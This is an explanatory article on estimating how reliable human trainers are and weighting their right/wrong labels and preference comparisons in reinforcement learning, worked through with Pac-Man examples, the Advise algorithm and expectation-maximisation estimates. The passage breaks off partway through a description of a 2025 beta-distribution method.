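# Estimating How Reliable Human Feedback Is, and Weighting It, in Reward Learning

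## What does it mean for human feedback to be reliable?

Many machine learning systems learn from human judgments. For example, a person marks a game-playing program's moves right or wrong, or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the system adjusts its behaviour to fit. But people make mistakes, and some make far more than others. If a system gives every judgment the same weight, a careless person influences it as much as a careful one. Researchers therefore try to estimate how often each person is right and weight their judgments accordingly.

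### Agents, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. Its goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, which can mean accepting less reward now to get more later.

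A tiny version of Pac-Man from *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, works well as an example. Pac-Man moves up, down, left or right on a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A state consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and which pellets remain. Pac-Man earns 10 points for eating a pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 500 for getting caught and 1 for every step.

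Suppose one pellet is left, on the square just to Pac-Man's right, and the ghost is far away. Moving right earns 10 + 500 − 1 = 509 points. If Pac-Man moves left first, he loses one point going left and another coming back before he collects the 509, for a total of 507 (ignoring a small discount that the experiments apply to later rewards). The agent's estimate of such a total is the Q-value of that action in that state. A new agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them over hundreds of games. A person who can see that "right" is the better move could save it much of that work.

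### Two ways of asking people

Such a person can comment while the agent plays. After an action, the trainer may press a button for "right" or "wrong", and the agent also keeps receiving its ordinary reward from the game. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues built an algorithm for this arrangement called Advise, which treats each label as evidence about which action is best in that state. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that the trainer does not have to be good at the task, as long as they can judge behaviour accurately.

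A group at the University of Bristol later extended Advise to several trainers of unknown quality. In *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), the trainers were infrared sensors and cameras in a house, which gave feedback on the choices of a wearable device. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) used simulated human feedback instead. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) added a way of choosing which actions to ask about.

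In the other arrangement, used for modern chatbots, annotators compare answers written by language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, treat the prompt as the state, the answer as the action, and the language model as the policy. In their example from a public dataset, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer.

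Developers usually feed many such comparisons into a reward model, which learns to give every answer a score. The standard formula is

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and a further round of training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the comparisons themselves.

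For reliability, the important difference between the two arrangements is whether the environment has its own reward. A Pac-Man agent that follows a bad label will tend to lose points, which is some independent evidence about the trainer. Erskine and colleagues note that methods which learn a reward model from human input typically assume no such environment reward. Without one, evidence about an annotator has to come from other sources, such as other annotators' choices or test questions with known answers.

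### How feedback goes wrong

Wrong labels have several quite different causes. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues collected these causes from survey research and earlier experiments with human labellers.

The mildest cause of unreliable feedback is a slip, where the person knows the answer but presses the wrong button because they are tired or distracted. Griffith and colleagues consider only this kind of error in Advise. They assume that the human knows the right answer and that noise enters between what the human means and what the agent observes.

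Guessing is different because the label isn't based on any knowledge. Survey researchers call it "straightlining" when respondents repeatedly pick the same option regardless of the question. Crowd workers paid per task have an obvious incentive to do this.

Other people try hard but lack the expertise or misunderstand the task. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a case in which labellers could not judge depth from a two-dimensional video, so the reward function learned from their labels missed the behaviour the researchers wanted. More effort from those labellers would not have helped much.

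Feedback can also be unreliable because the trainer is adversarial, meaning that they know the answer and deliberately give the opposite one. The Bristol group includes such trainers in its simulations.

It is hard to say how common each of these is among people who train AI systems. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue or response bias in this setting. Much of the list is therefore based on findings from ordinary surveys.

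The last cause is sincere difference of opinion, which probably shouldn't be described as "going wrong". Two attentive people may want different things from an answer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a true reward function might not exist when the judgment is a matter of taste. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language study by Ziegler and others in which the researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small set of items, and with their paid labellers even less often.

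Most methods nevertheless treat sincere disagreement as error. The formula above for reward models gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is choosing. As Liu and colleagues observe, this assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. Advise similarly assumes that each state has one best action.

This assumption causes trouble even in Pac-Man. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) compared labels from 26 volunteers with labels from a simulated trainer that knew one winning strategy. The simulated trainer marked moves wrong when they departed from that strategy, even if they belonged to another winning one. Over 1,000 games on one board, agents trained on the volunteers' labels averaged 462 points, compared with 444 for agents trained on the simulated trainer's labels. On a second board, the averages were 413 and 372.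 Part of the gap may have arisen because the simulated trainer gave no label for moves it had not encountered in its own training. Still, grading the volunteers by their agreement with the simulated trainer would have penalized them for good labels.

### Three quantities to keep apart

The basic measure of reliability in this literature is the consistency level, C, which is the probability that a given right/wrong label is correct. A trainer with C = 1 is always right, and one with C = 0.5 does no better than chance. A trainer with C below 0.5 is wrong more often than right, but the labels can still be useful. If C is known to be 0.2, reversing the labels makes them right 80% of the time. In simulations by Yamagata and colleagues in 2021, agents that estimated C while learning did about equally well with a trainer with C = 0.2 as with one with C = 0.8.

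Trainers can have the same C for different reasons. A trainer who knows the answer 60% of the time and guesses otherwise has C = 0.8, because half the guesses are right. A trainer who knows every answer but slips one time in five also has C = 0.8. In a footnote, Griffith and colleagues also distinguish C, the consistency of feedback, from the human's or the agent's confidence in that feedback.

The feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that a person gives any label after an action, whether or not the label is correct. The volunteers in the study by Cederborg and colleagues gave no label 30% of the time on average, so their L was about 0.7. The 2021 Bristol simulations assumed an L of 0.2. Over 1,000 actions, a trainer would give about 700 labels at the first rate and about 200 at the second.

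The number of labels matters because nobody observes C directly. The learner has only an estimate of it, and how good that estimate is doesn't depend only on how good the trainer is. Suppose we check two trainers' labels against an answer key and find that one was right on 4 out of 5 and the other on 800 out of 1,000. The estimated C is 0.8 for both, but someone guessing at random would get at least 4 out of 5 right about 19% of the time and would practically never get 800 out of 1,000.

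Precision puts a number on this. Yamagata and colleagues define it as one divided by the expected squared error of the estimate:

precision = 1 / E[(estimated C − true C)²].

If the true value is 0.8 for both trainers and their errors are independent, the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 divided by the number of labels. This is 0.032 for five labels and 0.00016 for a thousand, so the precisions are about 31 and 6,250. The estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points with five labels and a little over 1 point with a thousand.

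More labels make the estimate of C more precise, but they don't make the person more reliable. For example, a thousand labels from someone who chooses by tossing a coin give a very precise estimate that C is 0.5.

Metz and colleagues use "precision" differently, to mean how little a person's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Someone who misreads the rules in the same way every time is precise in this sense but may have a very low C.

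### How one label changes a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3. The rule then reads

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

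In the Pac-Man example, the agent might know only that exactly one of its four possible moves is best, so the odds that "move right" is best are 1 to 3. It moves right, and a trainer with C = 0.8 presses "right". The chance of that label was 0.8 if the move was best and 0.2 if it was not. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. If the trainer had pressed "wrong", the ratio would have been 1/4 and the odds 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

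A trainer who labels moves at random has C = 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the label leaves the odds unchanged. For a trainer who deliberately mislabels most moves, with C = 0.2, the ratio after a "right" label is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so the label lowers the odds that the move is right.

A second "right" label from the trainer with C = 0.8 would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 3, or 84%. This also assumes that the trainer's errors are independent of each other given the true answer. Cederborg and colleagues concede that this is only an approximation, because a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. In that case, the second label should multiply the odds by less than 4.

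### Learning rate and learning speed

Many learning algorithms use a simpler update, which moves the current estimate a fraction of the way towards the latest evidence. That fraction is the learning rate. If the running estimate of a trainer's C is 0.5 and the newest labels give an estimate of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the running estimate to 0.54, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.7. Yamagata and colleagues (2019) used the term in this sense for updating both C and Q-values.

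"Learning rate" sometimes also means how fast an agent improves at its task, though "learning speed" is a clearer name for that. For example, Griffith and colleagues compare the "learning rates" of several methods in a table that lists total rewards over 300 games, relative to an agent without human help.

A higher learning rate does not necessarily make learning faster, because an estimate that moves halfway towards every new piece of evidence also moves halfway towards the trainer's accidental inputs. The 2019 Bristol system used a base learning rate of 1/16 for C, which its designers describe as a good trade-off between overall learning speed and keeping noise out of the estimate.

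The Pac-Man calculation took C = 0.8 as given. Most learning systems have to estimate C while the labels are coming in. For each judgment, they have to determine how reliable the person is, how certain that estimate is, and how much to update on the judgment.

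## If a trainer's reliability is known, how much should each label count?

Suppose a trainer has a known consistency level of C = 0.8. Most earlier systems would turn the trainer's labels into some form of reward, such as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and let the agent learn from them as it learns from points in a game. Advise instead treats the labels as evidence and uses Bayes' rule to determine how much each one counts.

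### Why not treat a label as a reward?

Rewards add up over time, so an agent that gets a bonus for every approved move can sometimes get more reward by collecting bonuses than by finishing the game. Griffith and colleagues saw this when they tested a reward-based method with rare or inconsistent labels. Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close. In a second game, agents got stuck in endless loops if the bonus was larger than 1 point. Extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if, roughly, the bonuses around any loop cancel out, but human feedback generally doesn't meet this condition.

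Cederborg and colleagues add that giving consistent rewards would be very hard for a person, while judging whether the last move was good is much easier. If Pac-Man blunders and then escapes through a series of good moves, the penalty for the blunder has to exceed the total praise for the escape, and the trainer would have to keep track of all this while watching.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites Advise for the idea that feedback is information about the policy. It describes the recognition that feedback is not a reward as the central theoretical contribution of work on human shaping.

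### From labels to odds

Take one action in one state, and suppose the trainer has labelled it "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action really is right, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C, so the labels together had probability C^u × (1 − C)^v. If the action is wrong, the two probabilities trade places, which gives (1 − C)^u × C^v. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, dividing the first expression by the second gives

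odds that the action is right = (C / (1 − C))^n,

where n = u − v is the net label count. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label therefore have the same effect as two "right" labels alone. With C = 0.8, the odds are 4² = 16 to 1 in both cases, or about 94%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each "right" label adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the log of the odds, and each "wrong" label subtracts the same amount, which is called the label's log-odds weight.

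| C | One "right" label multiplies the odds by | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

As in the earlier Pac-Man example, labels count for nothing at C = 0.5, and below that they count as evidence for the opposite answer. The weight grows faster than C. One label from a trainer with C = 0.8 is worth about seven from a trainer with C = 0.55, and one from a trainer with C = 0.99 is worth more than three from the trainer with C = 0.8. At C = 1 the weight would be infinite and a single label would decide the answer, but the model restricts C to values strictly between 0 and 1.

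Using a single C means assuming that a trainer is as likely to criticize a good move as to praise a bad one. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) dropped this assumption. Its agent assumed that the chance of praise was 0.7 for a good move and 0.2 for a bad one, and that the chance of criticism was 0.3 for a good move and 0.6 for a bad one. (The two figures for bad moves add up to only 0.8.) With these numbers, praise multiplies the odds that a move is good by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, while criticism only halves them, so the agent has to count praise and criticism separately instead of relying on the net label count.

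### Choosing among several actions

Advise also assumes that exactly one action in each state is right, so praise for one action is evidence against all the others. The probability that an action is the right one is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^n, where n is that action's net label count. These probabilities form the feedback policy, which is the policy the agent would follow if it had only the labels.

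For example, suppose C = 0.8 and three actions have net counts of 2, −1 and 0. The powers of 4 are 16, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 17.25. The first action gets 16/17.25, or about 0.93.

A reviewer of the 2013 paper thought the assumption that people have only one best action in mind was too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise still works if a trainer approves of several actions, only more slowly. The formula supports this. If two actions each have a net count of 2 and a third has 0, the first two get about 48% each, so the agent favors neither of them over the other and rarely chooses the third.

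The same reviewer asked a harder question about trainers who change their standards on purpose. For example, a psychologist teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that early labels would guide exploration and that the agent's own experience of reward would eventually take over. This may take a while, because labels in Advise never expire. Five early "right" labels at C = 0.8 give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of a move, and the agent needs either very clear rewards or many new "wrong" labels to overcome them.

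### Combining labels with experience

Griffith and colleagues also had the agent learn from the game's own rewards, using Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The distribution narrows as the agent gains experience with an action. To turn these distributions into a policy, the agent repeatedly draws a value for every action from its distribution and counts how often each action has the highest value. An action that has the highest value in 20 of 100 draws gets a probability of 0.2.

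Advise multiplies this reward-based policy by the feedback policy, action by action, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, suppose the agent's own experience favours the second action:

| Action | Net label count | Feedback policy | Reward-based policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.928 | 0.2 | 0.883 |
| Second | −1 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.034 |
| Third | 0 | 0.058 | 0.3 | 0.083 |

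The labels outweigh the agent's experience here because that experience does not yet strongly favor any action. If it had given the three actions probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the second action would still have the highest probability after the multiplication, about 0.59.

Another reviewer objected that multiplying gives the two policies equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues pointed out that the probabilities already reflect reliability. With C = 0.55 instead of 0.8, the same labels produce a nearly flat feedback policy. The combined probabilities are then about 0.30, 0.41 and 0.30, so the agent mostly follows its own experience.

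Multiplying the policies works well if each policy's probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty. Bayesian Q-learning falls somewhat short of this because it tends to become confident too quickly. Griffith and colleagues compensated by tuning an exploration setting by hand.

Multiplication also requires conditional independence, meaning that once the best action is fixed, the trainer's mistakes are independent of the errors in the agent's own estimates. A tempting pellet that misleads both the trainer and the agent would violate this condition. Any belief the agent held before it saw labels or rewards should count only once, so Erskine and colleagues divide the product by the prior probability of each action. They assume that all actions start out equally likely, in which case the division makes no difference.

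### How well does it work?

Griffith and colleagues first tested Advise on simulated trainers so they could set C and the feedback likelihood L exactly. They used the small Pac-Man game and a version of Frogger in which a frog crosses a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A person worked out the best action in every state beforehand. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off all but one, so the assumption of a single best action held.

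"Policy Shaping: Integrating Human Feedback with Reinforcement Learning" compares Advise with three methods that convert labels into a reward of a chosen size. Action Biasing adds the converted labels to the Q-values when the agent picks an action. Control Sharing sometimes picks the action with the best feedback and otherwise lets the learning algorithm choose. Reward Shaping adds the converted labels to the game's reward. In all three, the influence of feedback rises when a label arrives and then decays at a fixed rate.

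The scores below cover the first 300 games, with 500 runs per method. A score of zero means the agent earned the same total reward as an agent without feedback, and a negative score means the feedback reduced the total reward.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
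| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Two headings in the original table seem to have been swapped by a printing error. The table lists L = 0.1 and C = 1 under "reduced consistency" and L = 1 and C = 0.55 under "reduced frequency", but the paper's text defines the two conditions the other way round. The text also attributes the large losses in Pac-Man to inconsistent feedback. That makes more sense, because labels with C = 0.55 are almost random and should leave Advise close to zero. The table above follows the text.

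Advise had the best score in six of the eight comparisons. It has an advantage when C = 0.55 because it gives the labels almost no weight, while the other methods give bad labels much more weight and can perform far worse than an agent without feedback.

Advise clearly lost one comparison, Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, where it scored 0.13 against 0.25 for Action Biasing and 0.17 for Reward Shaping. Griffith and colleagues think Action Biasing gave feedback too much influence, which happened to push the agent towards the goal. Action Biasing was also slightly ahead in Frogger with C = 0.55, but the difference of 0.03 is smaller than the spread between runs.

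The comparison somewhat favored Advise, which received the true C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. The researchers tested how much this mattered by varying the reward that Action Biasing assigns to a label. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 helped when C was 0.8 but badly hurt performance when C was 0.55, where a value of 0 was best. So Action Biasing can cope with unreliable trainers, but only if someone retunes this value for each level of reliability.

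The size of the game also matters. In a 6×6 Frogger with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, Advise still learned faster than the agent without feedback. Its parameter C describes the trainer, so it doesn't need to change with the size of the game. The other three methods, with their settings unchanged, had almost no effect, because the influence of each label faded long before the agent had learned the larger game.

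### What if the assumed C is wrong?

Nobody knows a real trainer's C exactly, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with the wrong value. The true C was 0.8, and the trainer labelled half of all moves. An assumed C of 0.55 gave each label about a seventh of the weight that 0.8 would have given it, and the agent learned hardly faster than it did without feedback.

Assuming a C of 1.0 did no harm and sped up learning. This result and the success of Action Biasing at the same L and C suggest that agents in these small games benefit from giving labels more weight than they would get under Bayes' rule. This may be because the trainer comments so often that later labels soon outweigh a wrong one.

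It would be risky to generalise from this. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially if labels are rare. In the full paper they still recommend the closest possible overestimate, and the same suggestion appears in one of the reviews. In a shorter version of the paper, they describe the gain as slight and recommend staying as close to the true value as possible, which seems safer.

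The test also didn't include a trainer with C below 0.5. If the agent assumes C = 0.8 and the trainer's real C is 0.2, every label gets a weight of the right size but the wrong sign, and more labels make the agent more confident in its mistakes. In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues tested a range of trainers with the assumed C fixed at 0.8 and found that a wrong value could severely hurt performance. They addressed this by estimating C during learning.

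### What happened with real people?

In the 2015 study by Cederborg and colleagues, the 26 volunteers first played Pac-Man themselves and then watched videos of the game. Pac-Man paused after each move, and the volunteers could press one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves. The researchers trained agents only afterwards, using each person's labels as a fixed dataset.

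Agents without any teacher averaged 426 points on one board and 354 on the other. The volunteers' labels raised these averages by 36 and 59 points. The simulated trainer added 18 points on each board.

Unlike the original Advise, the algorithm did not assume that only one action can be good. Cederborg and colleagues multiplied the reward-based policy by the separate probability that each action is good. In the three-action example, this would give the first action a combined probability of 0.43 instead of 0.88. An action without labels counts as 50% likely to be good, so praise can at most double an action's chances relative to an unlabelled one, while criticism can reduce them to almost zero. This version is better suited to trainers who approve of several good actions, but it learns less from each approval.

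Cederborg and colleagues suspect that the volunteers did better than the simulated trainer because they accepted any winning strategy. Sahni and colleagues examined this idea with simulated trainers in small grid mazes, and their results differed between mazes. In one maze, a safe route and a route past deadly pits were equally short. Agents learned more slowly from a trainer who approved of both routes than from one who approved of only one, even the dangerous one. They reached the best possible average reward after about 177 games when the trainer approved of both, and after about 109 when the trainer favoured the dangerous route. Limiting exploration seems to have helped more than approving of every good strategy. But when agents in a larger maze with pits started from random positions and needed to know the whole maze, the trainer who approved of everything good was among the best.

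The volunteers may therefore also have helped by steering agents towards strategies that are easy to learn. There is some evidence that people do this. In *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues found that 60% of their participants preferred to steer the agent away from the risky route.

The original Advise ignores silence, but the volunteers may have meant something by it. Cederborg and colleagues asked everyone to judge mirrored copies of the videos under new instructions. They told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the average scores fell from 462 and 413 to 447 and 371. They told the other half that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and the scores hardly changed (459 and 410). Fatigue is unlikely to explain the drop, because both groups did this round last.

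The researchers then changed how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as "right" improved learning, even with labels from people who had heard that silence would count against Pac-Man. This might have worked because most of the moves in the videos were good, rather than because people are silent when they are satisfied. The moves were better than random, and marking every one of them "good" also worked much better than marking them all "bad".

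All of this happened offline, so the volunteers never saw an agent respond to them. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had people train agents live by speaking to them. They compared a policy-shaping agent, which learned from spoken praise and criticism, with an agent that followed instructions such as "go right". The instruction-following agent earned more reward and frustrated people less. An instruction identifies the move the person wants, while "wrong" only counts against the move the agent just made.

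Cederborg and colleagues assumed that people are flawed but useful, and set C to 0.7 for all 26 volunteers without measuring how reliable they were. Labels from a volunteer whose true C was 0.9 should have counted about 2.6 times as much as they did, and labels from one who was guessing should not have counted at all.

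## How can reliability be estimated when the right answers are unknown?

With an answer key, an agent could estimate a trainer's C by counting correct labels. If 80 of the trainer's 100 labels matched the key, the estimate would be 0.8. But an agent with such a key would not need the trainer. The agent does have its own experience of the game, which gives it a partial and sometimes mistaken idea of which moves are good. In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues used that experience in place of the answer key.

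### Estimating the answer and the trainer together

The agent cannot observe whether an action is the best one in a given state. This yes-or-no fact is what statisticians call a hidden variable. If the agent knew it, it could estimate C by counting the trainer's correct labels. If it knew C instead, it could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the action is best, as Advise does. Since it knows neither, the algorithm starts with a guess for C and alternates between the two calculations. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation (EM), and researchers also use it to grade annotators against one another.

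As before, u and v are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels for the action, and n = u − v. Let p be the probability that the agent's reward-based policy gives to the action. This serves as the prior, meaning the probability before any labels count. The first step computes

odds that the action is best = p/(1 − p) × (C/(1 − C))^n

and converts the odds into a probability, P. The second step uses P to re-estimate C:

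new C = (P × u + (1 − P) × v) / (u + v).

If the action is the best one, the u "right" labels were correct; otherwise, the v "wrong" labels were. The numerator is therefore the expected number of correct labels, and the denominator is the total number of labels. The algorithm starts at C = 0.5 and repeats the two steps until C stops changing or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The first step multiplies experience and feedback in the same way that Advise does to choose actions. If the trainer has labelled other actions in the same state, the 2021 method scores each action as p × (C/(1 − C))^n, using that action's own p and n, and divides each score by the sum of the scores. The simpler version that Yamagata and colleagues built for the wearable device in 2019 considered each action separately.

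### Five labels and three different conclusions

Say a trainer has labelled a move "right" four times and "wrong" once, and the agent's experience gives the move a 0.7 probability of being right. At C = 0.5 the labels have no weight, so P is also 0.7 and the new C is (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1)/5 = 0.62. In the second round the labels have some weight, and the odds that the move is right are 7/3 × (0.62/0.38)³, or about 10 to 1, which raises P to 0.91 and C to 0.75. A higher estimate of the trainer's reliability raises the probability that the move is right, which raises the reliability estimate again, until C settles just below 0.80, the share of labels that were "right".

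The table shows what happens to the estimate of C if the agent starts with a different opinion of the move.

| Round | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Settles near | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The trainer gave the same five labels in all three cases. With p = 0.5, the estimate never changes. With p = 0.3, the algorithm concludes that the move is bad and that the trainer mislabels about 80% of the time.

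This happens because the labels only show that the trainer mostly gives the same answer about this move. A good trainer judging a good move and an adversarial trainer judging a bad one would both tend to produce four "right" labels and one "wrong". When p is 0.5, C = 0.8 and C = 0.2 fit the labels equally well, and either value makes them about a third more likely than C = 0.5 does. The algorithm stays at 0.5 only because the evidence for raising C is exactly as strong as the evidence for lowering it. The agent has to use its own knowledge to choose between the two.

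More labels for the same move would not change the direction in which the estimate of C moves. With 400 "right" labels and 100 "wrong" ones, an agent with p = 0.3 would still put C at 0.2. But the starting value of C can change the direction. With the original five labels and p = 0.3, an algorithm that started at C = 0.8 would settle at about 0.76 and treat the trainer as reliable. A starting value of 0.5 favors neither a reliable nor an unreliable trainer, so the direction depends on the agent's belief about the move.

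A single label produces even stranger results. If the trainer has only said "right" once, the second step sets C equal to P. With p = 0.7, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.84 to 0.93 and on towards 1, which would mean the trainer is never wrong. With p = 0.3, it falls towards 0, which would mean the trainer is always wrong.

### What the average measures

The agent keeps a running average of these estimates over the states and actions it visits, giving more weight to those likely to be more accurate, and uses that average as the trainer's C.

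It is useful to see what this average would measure if the trainer had labelled each move only once and all estimates counted equally. Each estimate would be 1 if the label agreed with the agent's own opinion of the move and 0 if it didn't. The average would then be the share of labels with which the agent agrees. Suppose the agent's opinions are right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent of the trainer's. Then

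expected estimate of C = q × C + (1 − q) × (1 − C),

because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. For a trainer with a true C of 0.8, an agent that is right 90% of the time would arrive at 0.74, and one that is right 60% of the time would arrive at 0.56. An agent that is right only 40% of the time would get 0.44 and start reversing the labels of a good trainer.

An agent that has learned nothing can still do better than this last one. If it has four possible moves and exactly one is best, it gives each move a probability of 0.25, so it judges every move to be "probably not the best". If it picks moves at random, that judgment is right 75% of the time. The formula then gives an estimate of 0.65 for a trainer with C = 0.8 and 0.35 for a trainer with C = 0.2. Both estimates are too close to 0.5 but on the correct side of it. With only two possible moves, the untrained agent gives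 each a probability of 0.5 and can't learn anything about the trainer.

The wearable device could compute either a less demanding set of features or a more demanding one. The 2019 system started its estimates of C at 0.5, and they rose as the agent learned. Yamagata and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent increasingly finding the feedback consistent with what it had learned, so the sensors that served as trainers need not have improved. The cameras ended up with a slightly higher C than the infrared sensors, as the researchers had expected, but the difference was so small that they doubted anyone could have chosen good values beforehand.

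A low estimate is therefore ambiguous. Yamagata and colleagues suggest in the 2021 paper that operators should look for the cause in either the trainer or the set-up, including the reward function. For example, if a badly designed reward favours behaviour that a competent trainer keeps marking "wrong", the agent's policy will come to conflict with the trainer's feedback. The agent may then give the trainer a C below 0.5 and treat each "wrong" as evidence that the action was right. A manager who looked only at the estimate might replace the trainer instead of fixing the reward function.

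The environment reward at least gives the estimate a direction, by indicating which annotators are reliable and which are reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimated a reward model and the annotators' reliability together from comparisons, without any environment reward, so its method treated annotators who disagreed with the majority as reversed. In synthetic tests, the stabilized version of the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, but in none of the runs with one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones.

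### Testing the estimates in Pac-Man

The 2021 experiments used the small Pac-Man game. To simulate trainers, Yamagata and colleagues trained a separate agent for 10,000 games, until it always cleared the board. They treated its preferred move in each state as the correct answer, then added errors and withheld some feedback to get the C and L they wanted.

In the main test, eight trainers labelled the moves of one agent. Their consistency levels were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each responded to about one action in five. The researchers ran 200 trials of 2,000 games each, comparing an agent that estimated each trainer's C with one that assumed 0.8 for all of them. The agent that estimated C earned clearly more reward than both the fixed-value agent and ordinary Q-learning without feedback. Its average estimates for all eight trainers converged towards the true values.

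The spread of reliability levels explains why the fixed value did badly here. If the eight levels were 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, the three trainers below 0.5 would on average cancel the ones at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the trainer at 0.5 would only add noise. That leaves the equivalent of one good trainer, the one at 0.9, whose evidence is blurred by the other seven. An agent that knows the levels can reverse the labels of the three worst trainers and learn from everyone except the one at 0.5.

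The researchers also tested trainers one at a time. When the agent estimated C, it performed better the further the trainer's true C was from 0.5, in either direction. The agent had to learn from the game's rewards that a trainer with a C of 0.2 was usually wrong, but this evidently did not hurt its performance much, since that trainer was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8.

The 2021 test included trainers who were wrong more often than right, so fixing C at 0.8 gave their labels a weight with the wrong sign and caused severe losses. Griffith (2013) describes Advise as coping well with an inaccurate estimate of C, but the inaccurate values in that test were on the same side of 0.5 as the true ones.

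The accuracy of the estimates in this experiment is probably not typical. The agent and the simulated trainers' answer key both came from Q-learning on the same game with the same rewards, so they would tend to agree on which moves were good. If a human trainer accepted other winning strategies, the agent would count some sensible labels as mistakes, and more experience of the game would not necessarily correct this.

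### A distribution for each trainer's C

The 2021 method starts from 0.5 each time it estimates C for a state and action, even if it has hundreds of labels from the same trainer for other states and actions. Suppose a trainer has agreed with the agent on nearly every familiar move, and now gives four "right" labels and one "wrong" label to an unfamiliar move with p = 0.3. The method includes an estimate of about 0.2 in the trainer's average, although it would be sensible to trust the trainer and rate the move more highly.

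Erskine and colleagues changed this in 2025 by giving each trainer one C that all states share. They also replaced the single number for C with a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, which shows how likely each possible value of C is. Its two parameters work like counts of correct and incorrect labels. In their experiments, every trainer began with Beta(90, 10), as if the agent had already checked 100 labels and found 90 correct.

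The new method also alternates between two steps. For each trainer, the first step adds up the expected number of correct labels, R, and incorrect labels, W, over every state and action:

R = sum of P × u + (1 − P) × v

W = sum of (1 − P) × u + P × v.

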